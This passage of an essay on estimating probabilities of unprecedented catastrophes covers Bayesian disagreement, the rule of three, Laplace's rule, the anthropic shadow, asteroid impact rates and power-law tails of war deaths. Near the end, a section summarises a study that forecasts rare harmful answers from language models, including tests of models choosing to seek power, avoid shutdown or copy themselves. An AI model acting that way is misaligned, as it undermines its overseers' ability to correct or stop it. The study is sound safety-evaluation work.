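The author's stronger claim, that a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors, is false for any view that assigns a probability to catastrophe by a particular date. If the 90% and 1% in the example above are probabilities of a catastrophe before 2100, the probability of reaching 2100 safely is 10% under the high-risk models and 99% under the low-risk ones. Reaching 2100 safely would therefore favour the low-risk models by a factor of 9.9. The claim holds only for a view that can always postpone the predicted catastrophe.

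The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is also a problem for the essay's claim that polarisation could be permanent. The essay's two ideal reasoners each give some weight to every computable model. If one reasoner gives an event probability zero, every computable model must do the same, and so must the other reasoner. Their priors are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and by the theorem each reasoner must be certain that their forecasts will eventually converge. The author cites Nielsen and Stewart for the case in which each side gives the other's mechanism a probability of exactly zero, but these reasoners don't do that. The essay's argument can still show that convergence might take far too long.

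The example of Bostrom and Yudkowsky is also weaker than it looks. The author concedes in a footnote that Bostrom doesn't defend a particular probability of catastrophe. Bostrom considers values from 1% to 99% and asks what people should do in each case.

A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* made a more general objection. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit saw an object the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could use physics and geology to work out that they would probably die. In the commenter's view, ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics bears on AI in a similar way. People who argue about AI risk appeal to models of how the world works, and their opponents test those models against other facts. The commenter thought an ideal reasoner could settle the question with information available today, for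 example by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligent AI.

The author agreed about the meteor, because the inhabitants know the mechanism even though the event is new to them, but said that people disagree about the mechanism with AI. The author also said that even a large amount of data doesn't help unless it discriminates between hypotheses. If a model of doom by deceptive AI and a model of safety through good institutions both predict today's algorithms and politics perfectly, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the data favor neither model. Unlimited computing power would let the reasoner calculate its prior exactly, but it wouldn't supply evidence that distinguishes the two models.

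This answer is conditional, and the commenter was disputing the condition. The author did defend it, on the grounds that successful models are modular. Someone who believes in doom can take the best available account of present-day economics, add a prediction of future disaster, and predict the present as well as anyone.

That is also true of asteroids. Someone could use Newton's laws up to 2050 and a different law after that, as in Goodman's "grue" example, and no observation before 2050 would count against the result. The author avoids this conclusion for asteroids by considering only reasonable frameworks, and the same restriction should apply to AI. Anyone who proposes a model of doom that adopts a rival's account of the present must also explain why the things that make that account work would stop working. A good explanation probably has consequences that people can check, and without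 one, other people can reasonably give the model a low prior.

The commenter is right that relevant evidence exists, but this does not show that an ideal reasoner would reach a single answer from it, let alone that actual people would do so in time. To find out how strongly the evidence favors one view over another, somebody would have to write down what each view implied about things people have since observed, and estimate the likelihood ratios.

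### When the same event is good news and bad news

The essay also argues that new evidence may widen the gap. Suppose a company's new AI model discovers many "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses in software that its makers don't know about. On a view like Yudkowsky's, this shows that AI capabilities are outrunning our ability to control them, so the risk goes up. On a view like Bostrom's, as the essay imagines it, the discovery might be a warning that leads governments to regulate, so the risk goes down.

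The author models the gap between two such views as a random walk, with some observations widening it and others narrowing it. Suppose the two sides' odds differ by a factor of 256, and each observation either doubles or halves that factor. If every observation halves it, the two sides agree after eight observations. If 40% of observations double it, they need 40 observations on average to agree, and if 49% do, they need 400. If 60% do, they have about a 4% chance of ever agreeing.

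The random walk is an assumption about how people will respond to evidence, and the author doesn't estimate what share of observations widen the gap. That share seems unlikely to stay constant in this example. The two sides read the discovery differently because one expects governments to respond effectively and the other doesn't, and within a few years both can see what governments did.

This example is also hard to combine with screening. If the discovery moves the two sides' probabilities of catastrophe in opposite directions, each side thinks the discovery discriminates between catastrophe and safety, so it can't also be uninformative about catastrophe for both. Both difficulties may exist, but they must affect different evidence.

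### Loss that has to be permanent

The essay's last argument concerns forecasts of existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. To verify such a loss, an observer would have to know that humanity would never recover. If civilisation collapsed in 2080, an observer in 5000 might find no recovery and record a permanent loss, but a recovery could still begin in 6000.

A computer that estimates the probability by simulating futures has the same difficulty. It has to stop each simulation at some point and classify the result, so any classification program will get some futures wrong. The author proves that the total probability of the misclassified futures can't fall below a minimum that depends on the program's length, and that each halving of this minimum requires at least one more bit of program. The author also shows that classifying all the simple futures correctly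 would require information that no computation can produce. People would have to supply that information themselves, and two people might supply different information.

The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because the minimum error it establishes can be tiny. For a program of ℓ bits, that minimum is about 2^−ℓ times a constant, so for a program of 200 bits, or 25 typed characters, it could be about 10^−60 times that constant. The actual error might be much larger, but the proof doesn't show that it is. It is also normal for an event to have a definite probability even though no finite record could verify that the event occurred. For example, the probability that a fair coin tossed forever will land heads infinitely often is 1.

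Extinction by a stated date avoids the problem. A simulation that runs to the end of 2100 shows whether any humans are left. A catastrophe depends only on a five-year death toll, so a finite simulation can settle that too. Borderline cases remain, such as deaths with several causes, but resolving them doesn't require endless observation.

A forecaster could define existential catastrophe in the wider sense as a sharp fall in the expected value of the future, one of the options Greaves discusses. Such a fall can happen on a particular day. But expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves asks which kind the definition should use. If each person used their own probabilities, Ada and Ben could disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had already happened.

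## Estimating the chance of something that has not happened

Forecasters who can't wait for their opinions to converge have to use the record they already have, and for most catastrophes it contains no events at all. According to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026), Japan is still the only country to have suffered atomic bombings. The second and last of these destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945, so the calendar years from 1946 to 2025 make a record of 80 years without nuclear war. (Nuclear war here means any use of nuclear weapons in war, and a small one might kill far fewer than 10% of the world's people.)

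The simplest estimate of the yearly chance is the number of wars divided by the number of years, but this gives zero, which hardly anyone believes is the true chance.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when a complication has never occurred in their own operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had the complication and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

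The formula is easy to derive. If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, and the years are independent, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long quiet record very improbable. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

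For 80 years without nuclear war, the 95% upper limit is 3.75% a year (3.68% without the approximation). As with the inspection of dams, the 95% describes only the procedure. The interval, from zero to 3.75% a year, is also very wide. Over the next 80 years, it allows anything from no risk to a 95% chance of nuclear war. A forecaster who wants a single number has to weigh the values in between, which requires a prior.

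### Laplace's rule of succession

A convenient family of priors for an unknown chance p is the beta distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

prior(p) ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The likelihood of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. The average value of p in a beta distribution is the first number divided by the sum of both, so after n quiet years

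P(war next year) = a / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like adding *a* + *b* imaginary years to the record, *a* with a war and *b* without. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) calls these imaginary years virtual observations.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a = b = 1, which makes every value of p from 0 to 1 equally probable. He applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The Jeffreys prior for this kind of data has a = b = ½. Both priors are shown below, along with one for a forecaster who in 1946 would have put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1%.

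| Prior | a | b | War next year | War in the next 80 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 1.2% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | ½ | ½ | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1% to begin with | 1 | 99 | 0.6% | 31% |

After eighty years without the event, forecasts that started at 50% and 1% are within about a factor of two of each other, so the prior has lost some of its influence. But the choice between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors still changes the 80-year forecast by 21 percentage points.

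Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another 80 quiet years is 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 160/161, which cancels to 81/161, so the chance of at least one event is about 50%. Eighty independent years with a 1.2% chance each would give 63%. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure because the forecaster doesn't know p, and each further quiet year would lower her estimate of it. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* models long-range forecasts in the same way, with a single unknown yearly rate drawn from a beta distribution.

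### What counts as a trial

Laplace's rule needs a list of trials, but nothing in the record determines that a trial lasts a year. If the forecaster counts days instead, 80 years without a war give 29,220 trials, and the chance of a war in the next 365 days is 365/29,586, or 1.23%, compared with 1.22% for yearly trials.

For the first year, yearly trials give a 50% chance of war and daily trials give 365/366, or 99.7%. "Every value of p is equally probable" is a very different claim about a daily chance than about a yearly one. Applied to a daily chance, it implies a 50% chance of war on the first day and, if that day is peaceful, a one-in-three chance on the second. After eighty years of peace, this absurd assumption has little effect on the forecast, but someone forecasting a new danger has no such record.

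Davidson ran into the problem when he estimated how soon researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted each year as one trial, starting with 1956, the year of a Dartmouth conference that most people regard as the start of the field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and Laplace's rule gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But the same rule implied that researchers starting in 1956 had a 91% chance of success within ten years. That chance falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly trials.

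His remedy is to base the chance of success in the first trial on common sense and the history of other technologies instead of accepting 50%, so he calls the result a semi-informative prior. If that chance is 1/N and a = 1, then the chance in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). One of his comparison groups is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. From four such groups, he estimated a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300, which reduces the 20% to about 4%.

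The length of a trial then no longer matters. Suppose someone gives a project like AGI a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. Then b is 180 if trials are years and 2,160 if they are months. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted growth in the computing power used to develop AI, instead of years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly enough to produce many trials in the following decade. Averaging over several versions, he put the probability at about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

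Very little of this comes from the failures. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1 in 300, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Davidson says that the first-trial probability is the most important input and that his arguments for it are fairly weak. He also left out all evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could revise.

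A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated explanation of Davidson's method, also rejects the starting point, arguing that the method is useless because a "first trial" for AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson partly answers this objection by arguing that nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the method amounts to a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take, which we can judge directly. This seems right, but it means that the forecaster is supplying the distribution.

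### When the years are not alike

The rule of three and Laplace's rule both assume that the chance is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect another's. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives both as requirements for the rule of three.

Suppose one historian thinks the chance of nuclear war was 2% a year for the first 40 years and 0.2% a year for the next 40, as governments learned to manage the danger. Another thinks it was 0.2% a year at first and then rose to 2%, as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. On both views, the probability of 80 years without nuclear war is 0.98⁴⁰ × 0.998⁴⁰, or 41%. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so the record favors neither. Yet if the rate each assigns to today persists, the first historian should expect a 15% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, and the second an 80% chance.

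Forecasters disagree in this way. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a chance of about 0.38% a year. *Samotsvety nuclear risk forecasts* (2022) considers this too high for the period since the Cold War, arguing that governments have adopted new methods of de-escalation and learned from close calls.

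Someone who agrees with the team might drop the Cold War from the record and start counting in 1992, because she thinks the world has become safer. With 34 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/36, or 2.8%, for the next year, which is more than double her earlier forecast. The limit from the rule of three also rises, from 3.75% to 8.8%. Both figures rise because the years she dropped had counted as evidence of safety. If she wants the forecast to reflect her belief that the danger has fallen, she has to put that belief into the prior.

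The assumption that years are independent can also fail. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction* points out that major wars last longer than a year, so a year of war is more likely to be followed by another. The nuclear record has no wars, but its quiet years may still have a common cause. If peace depended on one arrangement, such as the caution of two particular governments, 80 quiet years are closer to one long test of that arrangement than to 80 separate tests, and they are weak evidence about whatever replaces it.

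The most extreme change of conditions is the arrival of a technology that nobody has built before. There have been no trials, so n is zero and the formula gives a/(a + b), the average of the prior. If two forecasters put the yearly chance that such a technology causes a catastrophe at 1% and 20%, they have no record that could bring their estimates closer. With a = 1 for both, their estimates would fall to 0.9% and 6.7% after the technology's first ten years without a catastrophe. After 80 such years they would be 0.6% and 1.2%, but most of the danger the forecasters disagreed about would have passed by then.

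### How long humanity has survived

Natural dangers have a far longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of our species to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They then compared the probability of humanity surviving this long at various high rates with the probability at a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year.

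| Record | Length in years | Survival 10 times less probable | Survival a million times less probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

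This is the rule of three with different cut-offs. A 5% cut-off would give 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000, for the first row.

These are likelihoods, so in principle a prior could still override them. But to consider a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 as probable as one of 1 in 100 million after seeing the fossils, a forecaster would need to have favoured the higher figure by a million to one beforehand. Few people have priors like that, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the evidence once the forecaster accepts that the rate was roughly constant.

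Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked their result against other records. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Earlier human species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both fit the bounds comfortably. Smaller supereruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, but people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

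The bounds hold only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't cover nuclear weapons, man-made climate change or other risks our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, the risk in that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. However, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement.

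The result helps show which dangers account for people's extinction forecasts. At 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes would account for less than a tenth of the 1% chance of extinction by 2100 that the median superforecaster gave in the tournament. The rest must come from human-made dangers, which have no comparable record.

### The anthropic shadow

One worry about using the past this way is that nobody could find an event in their own planet's history that wiped out everyone on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters therefore make the most destructive kinds look rarer than they are.

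Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. The possible outcomes are no eruption (50%), an eruption with survivors (5%) and an eruption without survivors (45%). Only the first two leave anyone to study the geology. An eruption happens in 5/55, or 1 in 11, of those cases, so the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times what survivors would tend to observe. This factor is larger for deadlier eruptions. It is infinite for events that would certainly kill everyone, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probabilities based on the historical record.

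They think the bias affects hazards that we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supereruptions and asteroid impacts. It matters less where we have other evidence, like telescope searches for asteroids. It would barely affect the nuclear record, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors who remember them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds against this worry. If a species always took exactly 200,000 years to become able to study its own past, every species that did so would find at least 200,000 years of survival behind it, however dangerous its world was, and the record would be no evidence about the danger. But if the timing depended partly on luck, the few species to develop this ability in a very dangerous world would be those that did so early. With a typical extinction time of 1,000 years, they would usually look back on a history of only about 1,000 years,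 so a long record would still be evidence of safety. In the simplest model with this kind of variable timing, the bounds always rise by less than a factor of two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there was no bias to correct, and that Ćirković and colleagues overlooked survival as evidence. In a dangerous world we would probably have died out by now, so our survival favours a low rate of eruptions. Given that we survived, the eruptions we find do point to a true rate higher than the one we observe, but Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

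To check this with the numbers from the example, suppose geologists look back over eleven million-year periods and find one eruption. They compare the 1 in 2 chance per period that the shadow argument suggests with the frequency they observed, 1 in 11.

- Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of 0.14% if the chance is 1 in 2, and 39% if it is 1 in 11. Survival favours the lower figure by a factor of about 281.
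- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of 39% if the chance is 1 in 2, and 10% if it is 1 in 11. That favours the higher figure by a factor of about 3.9.

The combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 72. The deadliness of the eruptions does not affect this figure, because once we know how many there were, the chance that we survived all of them is the same under both hypotheses. The factor of 5.5 therefore correctly describes what survivors in a world with a known eruption rate should expect to find, but it doesn't follow that they should multiply what they do find by 5.5.

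Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to deny that survivors may count their own survival as evidence. In some cases, survival is not evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found such people even if the diet had no effect. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it.

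Thomas uses a Martian observer to decide which case is ours. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her, and watches the Earth. She could have seen everyone there die, so seeing them still alive is ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change what they conclude about eruptions. On this reasoning, the original bounds of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues need no correction, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

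The comparison with Jill depends on a premise about probability that Thomas admits is controversial. If someone doesn't yet know which person she is, learning her identity would favour worlds with few people over worlds with many, because she had a 1 in 10 chance of being this person in a world of ten people, against 1 in 100 in a world of a hundred. Reasoning from that initial ignorance can make disasters look more probable, even to Jill, because disasters reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas replies that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, whatever they would think if they had no idea who they were. That rule is sensible, but it is a prior assumption, and neither the fossils nor the volcanic ash could show that it is correct.

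## Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones

A forecaster with no record of large disasters may still have a long record of small ones. Astronomers, for example, can use the fireballs of small asteroids to estimate how often much larger ones hit, even though nobody has seen such an impact, provided they know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases.

Forecasters who extrapolate from small disasters to large ones have to assume that both come from the same process, and that the relation between size and frequency still holds for events larger than any on record. Asteroids are an unusual case in which forecasters can check these assumptions.

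### Asteroids

Researchers often write the relation as

R(>D) = R₀ × (D / D₀)^(−b)

Here R(>D) is the yearly number of impacts by bodies wider than D, R₀ is the observed rate for a smaller size D₀, and b determines how quickly the rate falls.

In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) used four records of fireballs and airbursts to estimate how often bodies wider than 10 metres hit Earth. Their estimates range from one impact every 2 years to one every 14, and one of the middle estimates is one every 3.6 years. This middle estimate can be extrapolated to bodies 100 times as wide, or a kilometre, by assuming that the impact rate is proportional to diameter^−b. With b = 2.7, which fits satellite records of fireballs, kilometre-wide bodies would hit 100^2.7 (about 250,000) times less often, or once every 900,000 years. With b = 1.8, which fits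 a record of low-frequency sound from airbursts, they would hit once every 14,000 years.

Astronomers can check these answers by counting large asteroids. They multiply the estimated number of asteroids by the average impact frequency per asteroid, as *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) explains. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids wider than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) reports that several earlier studies used an average of 2 impacts per billion years for each asteroid. At that rate, the roughly 920 asteroids would produce one impact every 540,000 years on average. That interval is within a factor of two of the one estimated from b = 2.7 and nearly 40 times as long as the one estimated from b = 1.8.

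The agreement is rough. Individual asteroids' chances of hitting the Earth differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single average is crude. The relation isn't a perfect power law either. *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (2017) links a relative shortage of asteroids 100–200 metres wide to a change from loose piles of rubble to solid rock at about that size. Even the rate for 10-metre bodies is disputed. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model based on telescope surveys, gives one impact every 17 years, and Cheng and Scolnic find that the rates from Earth's records are 2.2 to 21 times those from their own simulations.

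These errors matter less for asteroids than for other risks, because astronomers can look for the dangerous objects directly. Once they know an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate whether it will come near the Earth in the coming decades. If they have ruled out an impact this century by any of the 874 known asteroids wider than a kilometre, only the 50 or so undiscovered ones remain a threat, and the chance of such an impact falls from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 100,000. The search is less complete for asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could demolish a city. Astronomers have found 11,373 of these, and NASA estimates that another 14,000 remain undiscovered.

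Without such a check, a small uncertainty about b becomes a large one about the forecast. Telescopes record flashes when bodies a few centimetres wide hit the Moon. Cheng and Scolnic extrapolate from these flashes to estimate how often 10-metre bodies hit it, using three published values of b. They estimate one impact every 8 years if b is 2.18, every 14 years if b is 2.28, and every 140 years if b is 2.70.

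Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extrapolation works for asteroids only because they are a purely physical system. But researchers have also applied it to wars, where people's decisions matter a great deal.

### Power-law tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers rare, extreme outcomes. Let X be the number of deaths in a disaster that kills at least m people. X has a power-law tail if

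P(X > x) = (m / x)^α for every x above m

The number α is the tail exponent. Each time x doubles, the probability falls by a factor of 2^α, whether x goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Human height doesn't follow this pattern. If it did, and average height stayed the same, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (Clauset 2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*).

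Suppose a disaster kills at least a million people. The next table gives the chance that it kills at least 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population, and the chance that it kills all eight billion.

| Tail exponent | At least 800 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 90 |
| 1 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 700,000 |

To estimate the exponent from n disasters with death tolls x₁ to xₙ, statisticians usually calculate

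α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

with a standard error of roughly α/√n. If ten disasters give an estimate of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which includes every row of the table. In terms of likelihood ratios, if the true exponent is 1, ten disasters will typically favour it over 1.5 by a factor of only 2.6. A hundred disasters would narrow the interval to 0.8–1.2, but the chance of eight billion deaths could still be anywhere from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 48,000.

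### Deaths in war

The physicist and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their death tolls follow a power law. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

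A power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. (Clauset reports 1.53 because he describes the probability of each exact death toll rather than of exceeding it.) The fit is worse for less deadly wars. If the rate of new wars and the exponent stay the same, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

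Data from 51 wars are enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from an exponent of 1. But extending the same line to eight billion deaths would mean extrapolating to a toll 480 times that of the largest war in the data, which killed 16.6 million people. Using the range from 0.46 to 0.60 for the exponent, a war that had killed a million people would then have a chance of between 1 in 60 and 1 in 220 of killing everyone. This range covers only the uncertainty about the exponent, and not the possibility that the power law stops holding somewhere above 16.6 million deaths. It must stop somewhere, because with an exponent of 0.5 it gives the same war a 1 in 280 chance of killing 80 billion people, ten times the number alive.

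The other assumption is that the process stays the same over time. Only 5 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. This drop could have occurred without any change in the process, though many people think it shows that the world has become more peaceful. When Clauset simulated histories with no change, 62% of them had a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. He found that the lower rate of large wars would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant.

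Clauset notes that his tests have little power because there have been so few large wars. They rule out a dramatic improvement but could easily miss a smaller one, so that result doesn't show that nothing changed. People who think nuclear deterrence or trade has made large wars rarer and people who disagree can both keep their beliefs after seeing these data.

In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset discusses how long the world would wait for a war with a billion battle deaths if the process that produces wars stayed the same. The median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than about 400 years and a 5% chance of more than about 11,000. He warns against using these figures as predictions. People have been fighting for much longer than 1,339 years without such a war, so he concludes that the process can't always have been the same. He is almost certainly right,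 since far fewer than a billion people were alive for most of that time.

### What extreme value theory guarantees

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with tails. One of its main results, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, explains why so few shapes of tail come up. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use it to study wars. Take a threshold u, and let w be the amount by which an event exceeds it. For a large class of distributions, as u rises, the probability that the excess is at most w approaches

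G(w) = 1 − (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−w/σ), and the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event.

This guarantee means that the forecaster can know the general form of the distribution of extreme events without knowing the distribution of ordinary ones. But she has to estimate ξ from her data, and the theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. To apply the result, she also assumes that past and future events come from the same distribution.

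Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. Using the 331 conflicts above their chosen threshold of 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which gives a tail exponent of about 0.67 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80. If the same exponent holds up to eight billion deaths, a war that has killed a million people has about a 1 in 400 chance of killing everyone, compared with 1 in 120 for Clauset's central estimate. Cirillo and Taleb also repeated the estimate after randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and in more than 99% of these trials ξ stayed above 1.

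An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, but no war can kill more people than exist, so the true tail must have an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb point out that data far below this limit can't reveal it. The deadliest conflict in their data, relative to the population of its time, killed 19% of the world's people over almost a century. Up to that point, a tail with a limit looks almost identical to one without. The general form that the theorem describes may appear only at death tolls nobody has recorded.

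Because a conflict can't kill more people than the world's population, they transform the death tolls with a logarithm that stretches the range just below that limit out to infinity. They then fit a power law to the transformed tolls and convert the results back. For conflicts that kill at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, this gives an average toll of 36.9 million, compared with a plain average of 17.7 million for the recorded conflicts.

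The transformation is a sensible way to get a finite average, and raising the limit from 7.2 billion to 9 billion changes that average by less than a tenth. But the transformation also determines the shape of the tail near the limit. It implies, for example, that about 63% of the wars that kill at least 90% of humanity would kill at least 99%. No observed war could confirm or refute this, and a different transformation that fitted the recorded wars equally well could give a very different figure.

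The estimated frequency of large wars also depends on the choice of units. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths come 93 years apart on average if deaths are counted in absolute numbers, but 35 years apart if each toll is scaled up to today's population. Clauset objects to scaling because it assumes that a war's size grows in proportion to the number of people in the world, including those who live nowhere near it.

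### Rare behaviour in language models

AI developers face a version of this problem that they can partly test. They may try a few thousand queries on a language model before release, but users will send it billions, so a harmful answer too rare to appear in testing could still appear in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses extreme value theory to forecast harmful answers from language models. A query that a model usually refuses may still have a small chance p of getting a harmful answer. The researchers estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score. Extending this line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger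 set.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the base models behind them, they made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

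The average error in the first comparison was a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. The simpler method did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250.

They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where that probability had stayed below 50% throughout testing, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18.

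This is good evidence that extrapolation can work for AI when only the number of queries changes. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in testing, and they leave changes in that distribution to later work. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may use it in new settings. Either could produce queries unlike any in the test set, and the risk from those queries would not show up in a line fitted to the ten highest scores. The experiments also extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but testing it at that scale was not practical for them.

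### Weitzman on climate damages

The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which the answer depends entirely on the assumed tail. Suppose an economist has eleven equally reliable measurements of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and wants to know the chance of a response six standard deviations above their average. If she knows the true spread and the possibilities follow a bell curve, the chance is about 1 in a billion. But if she has to estimate the spread from the same eleven measurements, using the standard vague prior for it, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, because the true spread might be larger than the measurements suggest. The resulting distribution has a power-law tail, which gets thinner with more measurements but remains a power law for any finite number of them.

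In 2009 Weitzman combined a tail of this kind with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are and that its value has no upper limit. If consumption falls exponentially as temperatures rise, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The probabilities in a power-law tail fall too slowly to offset this, so the expected value of setting aside one more unit for the future is infinite. It would be finite if the temperature rise followed a bell curve of known spread.

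Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem", but he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. He showed that assuming a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

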